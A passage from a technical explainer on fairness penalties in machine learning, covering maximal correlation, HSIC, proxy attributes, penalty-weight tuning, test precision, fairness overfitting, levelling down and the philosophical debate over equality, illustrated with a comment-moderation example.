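Baharlouei and colleagues argue that HSIC captures only linear dependence and can be zero for strongly dependent variables. This is true for some kernels. If the similarity of two values is simply their product, HSIC is the squared covariance, which captures only linear dependence. But the claim is false for the Gaussian kernel and other "characteristic" kernels, for which HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. Baharlouei and colleagues concede that a suitable kernel can solve the problem, but warn that the computation may become intractable. As with MMD, that is not a serious obstacle when training in batches.

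### Experiments with maximal correlation

Baharlouei and colleagues compared maximal correlation, Pearson correlation and HSIC as penalties for logistic regression on Adult, bank marketing and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They plotted accuracy against the gap in positive decisions without giving the underlying figures. In the plots, maximal correlation gave the best trade-off, especially when the gap was small, and the other two penalties often could not reduce the gap below a certain level.

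The team attributes this to nonlinear dependence, but that explanation does not work for two of the four comparisons, where the attribute had only two values. The penalty estimates decision rates from average predicted probabilities, so with two groups and two possible decisions it is zero whenever the groups' average probabilities are equal, as is a Pearson penalty on those probabilities. Its advantage there must have come from something else, such as how the penalties are scaled. The other two comparisons used combinations of attributes, sex with marital status and sex with race, for which a penalty that handles several categories has an advantage. However, the German Credit test set had only 200 people to divide among those combinations.

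In reported results for a small neural network trained on the Adult dataset without a penalty, one sex's rate of positive predictions was 31% of the other's. Penalizing maximal correlation raised this ratio to 80%, while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.3% and training time rose from 731 to 915 seconds.

Estimating maximal correlation is harder for continuous variables, because the developer cannot list every combination of values. Mary and colleagues (2019) instead penalise an upper bound on the squared maximal correlation, using smoothed estimates of the distributions. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that this method scales poorly when the attribute has many dimensions. They also penalise several singular values rather than only the second, so the penalty covers more than the strongest pattern of dependence.

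Grari and colleagues use two extra neural networks to look for the best transformations, one for the predictions and one for the ages. The method standardises both outputs within each batch and averages their products, which gives the Pearson correlation of the transformed values. Training alternates between updating the two networks to raise this correlation and updating the main model to lower both the correlation and the main loss.

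The table shows their results on three regression tasks, before and after adding the penalty. For the last column, they divided the test data into 50 equal bands by the attribute and measured how far each band's average prediction was from the overall average.

| Task and attribute | Mean squared error | Estimated maximal correlation | Average difference across bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty by US census tract, share of women | 0.274 → 0.526 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.059 → 0.008 |
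| Motor insurance claims, driver's age | 0.945 → 0.971 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.008 → 0.002 |
| Violent crime by community, share of an ethnic group | 0.384 → 0.781 | 0.73 → 0.36 | 0.353 → 0.039 |

The penalty greatly reduced dependence on the attribute but roughly doubled the error on two of the tasks. Mary and colleagues' method gave similar results, and the experiments did not include a Pearson penalty, so the experiments do not show that the two extra networks improve results enough on real data to justify the added complexity.

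A low estimate of maximal correlation also does not prove independence. The networks may not find the best transformations, so the estimate is only a lower bound on the true value in the training data. For the penalised crime model, three estimators of maximal correlation gave 0.36, 0.10 and 0.17. The differences between bands are easier to check and explain.

These models predict a continuous outcome, so the developer cannot just compare people with the same true label. Grari and colleagues instead offer "equalized residuals", which requires the prediction error to be independent of the attribute. An insurer could then charge young drivers more if they really make more claims, but could not systematically overcharge them. On the census task, this criterion raised the error less, to only 0.334. Like criteria based on true labels, it protects people only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

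### Rankings

Ferrara and colleagues apply a rank-based correlation to existing lists, such as job candidates ordered by test score. Their method, published in November 2026, is a correction applied after scoring rather than a training penalty. It uses Kendall correlation, which counts pairs, so the correlation with age is zero if the older person ranks higher in as many pairs as the younger person does.

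Swapping two neighbours in the list changes the order of only that pair, so the method keeps swapping neighbours that are in the more common order until the counts of the two orders are close enough. If four candidates rank from oldest to youngest, the older one is ahead in all six pairs, and three swaps produce an even split. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no acceptable ranking reverses fewer pairs of the original list. They have no such general proof for the version that gives a swap more weight when the two scores are further apart.

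They then checked the rankings with measures that the method does not target:

| Dataset and attribute | Spearman correlation | Distance correlation | Normalised HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, poverty rate | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.300 → 0.143 |
| COMPAS, age | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.131 → 0.042 |
| Law school, undergraduate grades | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.032 → 0.003 |
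| German Credit, age | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.005 → 0.005 |

Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, fell by about 70% on the first three datasets, but distance correlation fell by 37% to 50%. Spearman and Kendall correlation both measure whether one variable tends to rise or fall as the other increases, so either can be zero even when people at both ends of the age range rank low.

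### Penalising related features

If nobody recorded the attribute, a developer can penalise correlation between the model's scores and features that tend to be associated with the attribute. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (*Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, 2022) call this method FairRF. To protect women in the Adult dataset without using the sex column, they penalised the scores' covariance with age, relationship and marital status.

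They prove a limit on how much correlation with the hidden attribute can remain. If a feature has correlation $r$ with the attribute and zero correlation with the score, then:

$$|\text{corr}(s,A)|\le\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is a weak guarantee unless the feature almost duplicates the attribute. The score's correlation with the attribute can still be as high as 0.71 when $r$ is 0.7, 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9, and 0.14 even when $r$ is 0.99.

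The experiments compared FairRF with a penalty on the true attribute. Each entry gives accuracy, followed by the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. LSAC is a dataset of law school admissions.

| Dataset and hidden attribute | No penalty | FairRF | Penalty on the true attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6%, 0.089 | 83.2%, 0.066 | 84.5%, 0.058 |
| COMPAS, race | 68.1%, 0.171 | 66.1%, 0.143 | 67.4%, 0.122 |
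| LSAC, sex | 80.5%, 0.016 | 79.6%, 0.007 | 80.1%, 0.004 |

FairRF narrowed the gap on every dataset, but using the true attribute gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy each time. On Adult, penalising randomly chosen features reduced the gap to 0.057, slightly more than the features Zhao and colleagues selected did. The choice mattered more on COMPAS, where random features left a gap of 0.161 and lowered accuracy to 63.7%.

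FairRF also learns a weight for each related feature by minimising the total penalty. This favours features that already have little covariance with the scores, which may not be the ones most closely related to the hidden attribute. Without any records of the attribute, the developer cannot check whether the weights make sense.

### Estimating group membership

Lin and Booth (April 2026) estimate the hidden groups from the features. They assume that the data are a mixture of several populations, each with its own typical feature values, and calculate the probability that each person belongs to each population. They then remove the estimated group differences from the features and penalise the covariance between the scores and the estimated membership. For data with many features, they first select a small number that help to predict the outcome. In a heart dataset with 452 patients, this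 step kept six of the 279 features.

The features must contain enough information to separate the groups. A single yes-or-no feature is not enough for two groups, because the model has three unknowns (the size of one group and the rate of "yes" in each) and the data provide only one rate. Two groups require at least three such features, which provide seven independent probabilities for seven unknowns, though even that does not guarantee a unique answer.

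A mixture model also might not find the groups the developer cares about. In Adult, it might separate young single people from older married people instead of men from women. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the estimates had an AUC of 0.70 for sex in Adult, 0.62 for race in COMPAS and 0.57 for sex in the heart data. Lin and Booth report a group gap of 0.058 on Adult with 83.7% accuracy, but they measured the gap between estimated groups, so it is not comparable with the gaps that other methods left between men and women.

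Estimates from outside information can be more reliable. A common method in the United States uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combines such probabilities with a small sample of people whose group is known.

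Two estimators of the gap use each person's estimated probability of belonging to group 1. The first compares weighted averages of the decisions, counting someone with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a member of group 1 and 0.2 of a member of the other group. The second is the slope of a regression of decisions on the estimated probability.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two areas. Group 1 makes up 20% of the first area and 80% of the second, and the bank knows only these percentages.

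| | Group 1 refused | Group 0 refused | Everyone refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First area | 60 of 200 (30%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 22% |
| Second area | 280 of 800 (35%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 33% |

The true refusal rates are 34% for group 1 and 21% for group 0, a gap of 13 percentage points. The weighted averages give a gap of 6.6 points and the regression gives 18.3, so the true gap lies between the two estimates.

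Elzayn and colleagues prove that this always happens in a large enough sample if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability, members of group 1 must have more refusals on average. Within each true group, refusals must rise with the estimated probability. If both relationships are reversed, the two estimates swap roles. If only one is reversed, the true gap may not lie between them.

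The method checks these conditions with the small labelled sample. During training, it limits the regression estimate on the whole dataset and uses the labelled sample to enforce both conditions. On voting data, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods, and accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points less for the same fairness limit.

Penalising only the correlation with estimated probabilities is risky. If a model refuses 25% of applicants in both areas, its decisions are uncorrelated with the estimates, but it could be refusing 45% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 in the first area, and 27.5% and 15% in the second. The true gap in refusal rates between the groups would then be 12 points. A representative labelled sample would reveal the problem, because refusals within each group fall as the estimated probability rises. A sample of volunteers might not,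 if people who disclose their race differ from those who do not.

A developer with several thousand labelled people from each group can avoid these assumptions by applying an ordinary penalty to their data. Estimated probabilities are more useful when the labelled sample is too small to measure the gap directly but large enough to check the two conditions.

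## Setting the penalty weight and testing the result

No formula gives the right penalty weight λ, and a weight that suits one penalty may be far too small for another. In their benchmark of training-time methods, Han and colleagues tried weights from 0.2 to 4 for a penalty on the gap between average scores, but from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC. The developer has to find the weight by training models and measuring them, in this order:

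1. Choose the fairness metric, the largest acceptable gap and a rule for setting the threshold.
2. Build batches in which every group appears.
3. Train models over a range of weights, with several random seeds at each weight.
4. Plot accuracy against the gap to get the trade-off curve.
5. Choose a weight using validation data, which the models did not train on.
6. Measure the chosen model on test data that played no part in the earlier steps, and report the result with error bars.

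### The metric and the threshold

It is best to choose the fairness metric before seeing the results, because a developer who has already seen them can often find a metric that makes the model look fair. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the Adult dataset, most penalties narrowed the gap between men and women in the rate of positive decisions but widened the gap in true positive rates. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much fairness metrics conflict and examines how conclusions about fairness change with the threshold.

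The threshold should be chosen by a rule because a penalty can change everyone's scores. Suppose a penalised model gives all comments lower scores, so that at a threshold of 0.8 the two groups' false positive rates fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. The gap halves only because the site removes fewer comments, including fewer abusive ones. The comparison is fairer if each model's threshold is set on validation data, for example where the model catches 80% of abusive comments. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) also tunes each model's thresholds separately on validation data.

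### Chance correlations in a batch

Even if scores do not depend on the attribute at all, a batch will show some correlation by chance. With $n$ examples, its average absolute value is approximately:

$$E|r| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,(n-1)}}$$

Part of the penalty therefore comes from chance correlations. These are positive as often as negative, so their effects mostly cancel over many batches, but they make training noisier and can hide a small real correlation. The last column of the table gives the share of batches whose correlation has the wrong sign when the real correlation is 0.05. In those batches, the penalty pushes the groups' scores further apart.

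| Examples in the penalty | Average absolute correlation by chance | Batches with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 256 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 5% |

The amount of chance correlation in a batch depends on how many examples enter the penalty, which can be far fewer than the batch size. If the site knows the attribute for 10% of its commenters and 85% of comments are acceptable, a conditional correlation penalty uses only about 22 examples from a random batch of 256, and the correlation's magnitude averages 0.17 by chance alone. A developer who sees the penalty level off at that value cannot tell whether any real dependence remains. Computing the correlation once over the whole validation set gives a much more reliable estimate.

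Drawing half of the batch from each group also makes a real difference between the groups easier to detect. The same gap between average scores produces a larger correlation when the groups are equal in size, while the correlation expected by chance does not depend on the groups' sizes.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of sampling on COMPAS with sex as the attribute. The table shows the gap between the groups' average predictions on test data.

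| Penalty | Training examples | Ordinary batches | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between average scores | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Gap between average scores | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 250 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| HSIC | 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 2,500 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

The improvement is large for the first two penalties, especially with more data. But a smaller gap can also come from lower accuracy, so a developer should compare accuracy too. Balancing the whole batch also gives the smaller group more weight in the main loss than its share of the population. Using balanced batches only for the penalty, as Google's MinDiff software allows, avoids this.

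### Choosing a weight

A sensible first set of weights is zero followed by values that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) started with eight weights from 0 to 5,000 and used validation results to decide which others to add. In one of their comparisons, the weight selected for one method was the largest available in all five runs, which suggests that the range should have extended higher.

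A larger weight does not always produce a smaller gap. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on the Adult dataset, the gap in positive decisions fell from 6.7 to 2.8 points. Doubling the weight to 0.1 made the gap larger.

Suppose the comment site trains five models at each weight and gets these average results on validation data:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
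|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 5.0 points |
| 0.1 | 90.7% | 3.9 points |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 89.8% | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 86.5% | 1.4 points |

If the site accepts a gap of up to 2 points, the best of these weights is 1. A weight of 3 lowers accuracy further without narrowing the gap. The site could also try weights between 0.3 and 1, since one of them might meet the limit with higher accuracy.

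To compare two kinds of penalty, the developer should plot a curve for each and compare accuracy at the same gap. Testing each penalty at only one weight can mislead. In the table from Laakom and colleagues, HSIC with ordinary batches left a gap almost four times as large as the penalty on average scores did, but a larger weight on HSIC might have made its gap the smaller one.

Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 3 points, and each validation measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 1.5 points on average. Averaging over seeds reduces the part of this error that comes from training, and the developer can get a fresh measurement of the chosen model's gap from the test data.

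Another approach is to set a limit on the correlation and adjust the weight during training. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) does this with a Lagrangian method, which caps an estimate of maximal correlation and changes the weight according to how far the model exceeds the cap. This removes the search over weights, but a developer who cares about false positive rates still needs validation data to find which cap gives an acceptable gap in those rates.

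### How precise is the test?

Suppose a model's true false positive rate for a group is 10%, and the test set contains 50 acceptable comments from that group. The standard error of the measured rate is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

The measured rate could easily be 6% or 14%. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would take 900 acceptable comments.

The gap between two groups is even noisier. With 50 acceptable comments from each group, its standard error is 6 points. Researchers usually report the absolute gap, so chance errors do not average out to zero. A model with no real gap would show a gap of about 5 points on average. A small test set can therefore make a fair model look as unfair as the original comment classifier.

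The bootstrap gives error bars for almost any metric. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections in early warning systems, used 5,000 repetitions for each result, including those for a group of only 42 people.

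Bootstrapping one trained model measures the uncertainty from the test sample but not from training. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates the two. In one experiment, the researchers trained a new classifier on each sample of 1,000 people. In another, they trained a single classifier and measured it on repeated samples of the same size. A developer who wants to know whether the method works needs to measure both kinds of uncertainty, while one who has already chosen a model to deploy mainly needs to measure the uncertainty from the test sample.

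To test whether a penalty changed the gap, the developer should measure the models trained with and without it on the same resampled examples and compute an interval for the difference. The legal classification study did this with 10,000 resamples of 1,000 documents and repeated the comparison for five seeds. The interval did not consistently exclude zero across the seeds for any legal article. The study's ethnicity results also relied on only 136 or 59 documents, depending on how the researchers identified the group.

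A model can be unfair even when the interval for its gap includes zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) compares two ways of auditing small groups over 20 random splits of the data. For one small group, the measured gap alone indicated a violation in about half of the splits, whereas a test that accounted for the group's size gave the same result in every split. A test on so few people can still miss a large gap, so the developer should report the largest gap the interval allows.

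### Gaps that return on new data

A model can have almost no gap between groups on its training data but a large one on new data. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the difference between men and women in AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. The table averages these gaps over the five conditions.

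| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Difference in main loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

On the test set, two of the penalties nearly doubled the gap between men and women. But that set had only 234 images, and the methods differed much less on the validation set, which had about 45,000. The evidence that these penalties did little good is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made the gap much worse. The third penalty narrowed the gap on the test set, but for one condition it also increased the differences between age groups.

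The experiment is also an imperfect test of error-rate penalties. Cherepanova and colleagues divided the error terms by the size of the whole group rather than by the number of people with the relevant label, so the penalty can be positive even when error rates are equal. They also evaluated AUC, which none of the penalties directly targets.

As explained earlier, a conditional penalty stops influencing training once a network has memorised its training labels. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* notes that this does not apply to demographic parity. If base rates differ between groups, a penalty that compares everyone regardless of label remains active even when the network fits the training labels perfectly.

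The same paper tested early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large model weights) and "flooding" alongside the MMD penalty, and all three made large networks fairer. Flooding replaces the main loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$ for a small constant $b$. When the loss falls below $b$, training pushes it back up, so the network never fits its labels perfectly. Flooding worked best on CelebA, and early stopping worked best on a dataset of bird photographs.

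Overfitting is also severe when few people have disclosed the attribute. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes a test of MinDiff on Adult in which the penalty used only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates soon vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data. Letting the penalty change fewer parameters may help, as in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023).

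A model can look fairer on validation data than it is on new data if the validation data are too similar to the training data. Cherepanova and colleagues tried to make face recognition equally accurate for men and women by requiring a wider separation between women's faces during training. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on validation photographs but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on test photographs. The validation set contained new photographs of people in the training set, while the test set contained only new people. For the same reason, a comment site should put all comments by one author in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

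Computing the penalty on the validation data doesn't solve the problem either. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with the X-ray model, and all three penalties still left a larger test gap than ordinary training did. A developer who does this also needs another dataset to choose the weight, because the validation data now influence training.

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, which they published in 2023 and revised in 2024. It covers 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets, mostly census records and photographs, with a further test on the Jigsaw comments.

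HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though it did worse on images. For most methods, a larger weight reduced the gap, but results from adversarial training varied so widely that the weight gave little control. Google's researchers had also found adversarial training unstable in production.

On tabular data and images, fairness varied much more than accuracy during training, so the gap can depend heavily on when training stops. Han and colleagues stopped once the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had become very small, and found that this gave stable results. A developer should choose the stopping rule in advance, because picking the moment with the smallest gap is another way of selecting a lucky measurement.

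On comments, by contrast, changing the weight had no clear effect on the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, although it did affect the ratio of those rates. A weight range from census data may therefore not work for text on a comment site.

Some popular datasets are poor tests of fairness methods. Over ten runs without a penalty, the gap in positive decisions between men and women in German Credit averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. In a census task of predicting whether people had moved house, the gap was only 0.2 points, leaving almost nothing for a penalty to correct. Results from different papers are also hard to combine because researchers prepare the data differently. Reported accuracy on Adult varied by 17 percentage points across the papers Han and colleagues compared.

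The benchmark did not include a Pearson correlation penalty. The most similar penalty it included was on the gap between average scores. HSIC outperformed that penalty and so plausibly outperforms correlation too, but the result does not establish this, because correlation's scaling changes how a model can lower the penalty. Han and colleagues divided their data only into training and test sets. This is reasonable for comparing whole trade-off curves, but a developer who chose a weight from such a curve would need new data to test the chosen model.

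### A recent test of correlation

Petrulionyte and colleagues tested a correlation-type penalty in July 2026 on models that predict a number instead of a category. The penalty is $R^2$, the share of the variance in predictions that the sensitive attributes linearly explain. With one attribute, it is the squared Pearson correlation. They measured unfairness by how much the average prediction varies with the attributes, so their metric doesn't measure differences in the spread of predictions.

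In a simulation, they included a feature whose average varied with the attributes along a curve but had no linear correlation with them. The $R^2$ penalty could not detect the resulting differences in average predictions. One of the team's own methods, which uses a second network to estimate the average prediction at each attribute value, came close to the best possible trade-off.

They then predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities, using ten demographic measures as the sensitive attributes. The $R^2$ penalty reduced unfairness the most, but it also reduced accuracy much more than the other methods did. The team's two methods and HSIC gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness over most of the range.

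The HSIC result is surprising at first, because this version used linear kernels and, like $R^2$, cannot detect nonlinear dependence. The main difference between the penalties is that $R^2$ divides by the variance of the predictions, so the result is consistent with the earlier suspicion that this scaling causes some of the correlation penalty's loss of accuracy. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling, because the HSIC model was linear with an exact solution and the $R^2$ model was a neural network.

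The researchers were careful not to overstate their evidence. Their five splits came from the same communities, so they are not independent datasets. Even if the splits were independent and one method did better on all five, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625. The experiment also compared all communities regardless of their true crime rates, so it provides no direct evidence about conditional correlation penalties.

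### When measures of the same thing disagree

For models that predict a number, even two estimates of the same fairness criterion can rank models differently. One approach asks how much more likely a prediction $\hat{y}$ is in one group than in the other. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is:

$$\frac{P(\hat{y}\mid A=1)}{P(\hat{y}\mid A=0)} = \frac{P(A=1\mid \hat{y})}{P(A=0\mid \hat{y})}\cdot\frac{P(A=0)}{P(A=1)}$$

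An auditor can therefore train a classifier to guess the group from the prediction and use its probabilities to estimate the ratio. If the predictions are independent of the group, the ratio is 1 everywhere.

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested how much the choice of classifier affects fairness estimates. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, estimated every model's fairness with several classifiers, and compared the resulting rankings. Logistic regression and two close variants mostly agreed, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. But the correlations for independence were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 between one of those variants and a classifier with a polynomial kernel. For another criterion, two kernel classifiers had a correlation of −0.70 on insurance data, so models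 that looked fairer by one estimate tended to look less fair by the other.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because logistic regression on a single prediction mainly detects whether one group's predictions are higher, while a kernel classifier can also detect differences in the shape of the distributions. But Almajed and colleagues also found that the estimates became less consistent as the difference between the groups grew. Classifiers then often gave probabilities above 0.999, where a tiny error greatly changes the ratio. Average predictions for each group and gaps at several cutoffs are easier to check.

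### What to report

Whatever penalty the developer used, the results should include several measurements that it did not directly target. Each can reveal a different failure:

| Measurement on test data | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| False positive and false negative rates for each group | The gap closed because one group's results got worse |
| Rate of positive decisions for each group | Biased labels or unequal selection that error rates hide |
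| Correlation and average scores within each true label | The averages match but the decisions do not |
| Largest gap in error rates over all thresholds | The model is fair only at the current threshold |
| Main loss and calibration for each group | The penalty damaged the probabilities without changing many decisions |
| The same gaps on training data | The model learned to satisfy the penalty only on examples it had seen |
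| Gaps for other attributes and for combinations of attributes | A smaller gap between men and women came with a larger one between age groups |
| Number of people with each label in each group, with error bars | The test set is too small to support the conclusion |

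## When a smaller gap does not help the disadvantaged group

Suppose the comment site adds a fairness penalty, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 12% in group 0 and from 10% to 12% in group 1. The gap is gone, but the site now wrongly removes 108 of group 0's 900 acceptable comments, up from 45. It also wrongly removes 96 of group 1's 800, up from 80, so the group the penalty was supposed to protect is worse off.

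Any penalty on a difference between groups can shrink without helping the disadvantaged group, because the difference between two rates does not depend on how high they are. If acceptable comments from both groups have the same score distribution, with 12% above the threshold, then the conditional correlation, distribution-matching and error-rate penalties are all zero. They would also be zero if the shared distribution had only 5% above the threshold, so only the main loss distinguishes the two outcomes.

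If the penalty weight λ is high enough, the main loss no longer discourages wrongful removals in group 0. As in the weighting scheme of Agarwal and colleagues, if the main loss is the error rate, an extra wrongful removal in group 0 lowers the total loss once λ exceeds 0.45. Training can then reduce the total loss by raising group 0's rate to 10% and leaving group 1's unchanged. Philosophers call this levelling down. Something similar happened with Group 2 in Google's classifier, where the gap narrowed although the group's false positive rate did not fall.

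Levelling down alone does not explain why both groups would end up at 12%. Error rates of 10% in both groups would give the same zero gap with fewer mistakes, so the total loss would be lower. A model that makes both groups worse off has either failed to learn something it could have, or learned something that does not carry over to new data.

### Image classifiers that became less accurate

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found this problem in networks trained on the CelebA photographs to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses, bangs and smiling. They used sex as the sensitive attribute and averaged the results over 13 attributes. One method they tested, a conditional correlation penalty without the scaling, penalises the squared difference between men's and women's average scores on photographs whose true label is positive.

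They compared each method with a similar model trained without it. The table also includes their proposed remedy, which creates extra training images. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Lower group's true positive rate | Lower group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on average scores | 12.5 → 3.8 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| Fair Mixup (penalty on blended examples) | 8.0 → 3.6 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 91.4 → 86.4 |
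| Reweighting examples | 15.2 → 7.7 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Separate outputs for each sex, combined | 15.2 → 9.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 89.5 → 88.9 |
| Extra generated images | 12.5 → 14.3 | 61.3 → 59.8 | 90.1 → 90.4 |

The penalty on average scores removed most of the gap in true positive rates by lowering both groups' rates, the higher one from 73.9% to 56.1%. Accuracy hardly changed in the more accurate group but fell in the other, so the difference in accuracy grew from 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points. A developer who checked only the gap in true positive rates would have judged the penalty successful.

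Reweighting and separate outputs both raised the lower true positive rate, but every existing method that Zietlow and colleagues tested reduced accuracy in the less accurate group. Where true positive rates fell, some of the drop may have come from models predicting each attribute less often, which a lower threshold could partly reverse. That would not explain the whole problem, because accuracy fell too.

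Zietlow and colleagues explain the result by dividing each group's error into three parts. $N$ is noise from disagreement about the labels, $B$ is bias, meaning systematic error that the model makes whatever sample it trains on, and $V$ is variance, the error that comes from the particular training sample. For groups A and B, the gap in error is:

$$\left|\,N_A + B_A + V_A - (N_B + B_B + V_B)\,\right|$$

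A simple model trained on census data has high noise and bias even on the training data, so a penalty can measure and reduce them. A large network can fit nearly every training image, and each image has only one recorded label, so the noise $N$ and bias $B$ measured on those images are close to zero. The gap on new images is therefore roughly the difference in variance, $|V_A - V_B|$, which a penalty computed on the training images cannot measure. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that such penalties may narrow the gap by adding noise to training, though they did not test this directly.

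The argument, like the earlier point about memorised labels, applies to all three kinds of penalty when they are computed within one true label, but not to penalties for demographic parity. The experiments did not include an MMD penalty or one with a steep surrogate, so they do not show whether either would do less damage in this setting.

Their remedy aims to reduce the variance directly:

1. Use held-out data to find the group with the lowest accuracy.
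2. Choose an image from that group and several similar images with the same label.
3. Use an image-generating network to create a blend of them, and add it to the training data with that label.

When the groups were men and women, the benefit was small. In a test with only 10,000 training images, accuracy in the less accurate group rose for 28 of 32 attributes, usually by less than half a point. The gap in true positive rates widened slightly, as in the table.

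The method helped more when the groups were defined by both sex and the true label, such as men without eyeglasses. With 160,000 images, overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, but the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the error rate of the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group. The choice of error rate still matters, because a model can reach a perfect true positive rate in every group by predicting "yes" for everyone.

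### Can equality justify making people worse off?

Political philosophers disagree about whether levelling down has any value. The "levelling down objection", which Derek Parfit named, holds that making better-off people worse off is not an improvement in any respect if it helps nobody. Its proponents argue that if equality were valuable in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be good in one way, which they find absurd.

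In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) accepts that implication but denies that it is absurd. He argues that it is unfair that some people are born blind and others are not, and that unfairness is bad. He does not conclude that everyone should be blind, because equality is only one value among several and others can outweigh it.

He argues that the objection assumes one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for people. Most people think a world where vicious sinners live better lives than saints is worse, in at least one respect, than a world where both get what they deserve, even if the saints are equally well off in both. If desert can matter without making anybody better off, then perhaps how people fare relative to one another can too.

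Even so, equality may not be able to count for much. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still limits how bad inequality can be under one measure of it. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose each person's complaint is the distance between them and the best-off person, and we add these complaints together. If one person is better off than 1,000 others, taking one unit of welfare from that person reduces the total complaint by 1,000 units. For this not to count as an overall improvement, a unit of complaint must matter less than a thousandth as much as a unit of welfare.

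A fairness penalty also gives equality a limited weight alongside another goal, and λ sets that weight. At a λ of 1, the comment site would accept 45 more wrongful removals in group 0, raising the overall error rate by 2.25 points, to close a 5-point gap. Developers who state the weight in these terms make it easier to judge whether it is reasonable.

Relative standing plausibly matters more in some applications than in others. If an employer has a fixed number of jobs, rejecting more people from one group creates places for the other. On a comment site, removing a comment from group 0 does not restore one from group 1. Equality is a weak reason to remove more acceptable comments there when the site could aim for lower removal rates instead. Members of group 1 could still object that the site silences them twice as often, and some egalitarians hold that people have a duty to promote equality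 whether or not it produces a better outcome.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises measuring fairness only by gaps and proposes minimum rate constraints. A cancer screening program, for example, could require the model to detect at least 90% of cancers in every group. It could not meet this target by missing more cancers in the group it already serves well. Similarly, the comment site could set a maximum false positive rate, such as 6%, for each group. It would also need to check how much abuse it catches, since it could meet the limit by removing very few comments.

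A developer can combine such a limit with a penalty. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes pairing equality with a baseline for each group, so that reducing inequality cannot push the better-off group below its baseline. The site could cap group 0's false positive rate at its original 5% and penalise the remaining gap. If the model cannot improve group 1's results without exceeding the cap, the gap stays, and the developer can infer that the model needs better data or features.

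### Winners and losers within each group

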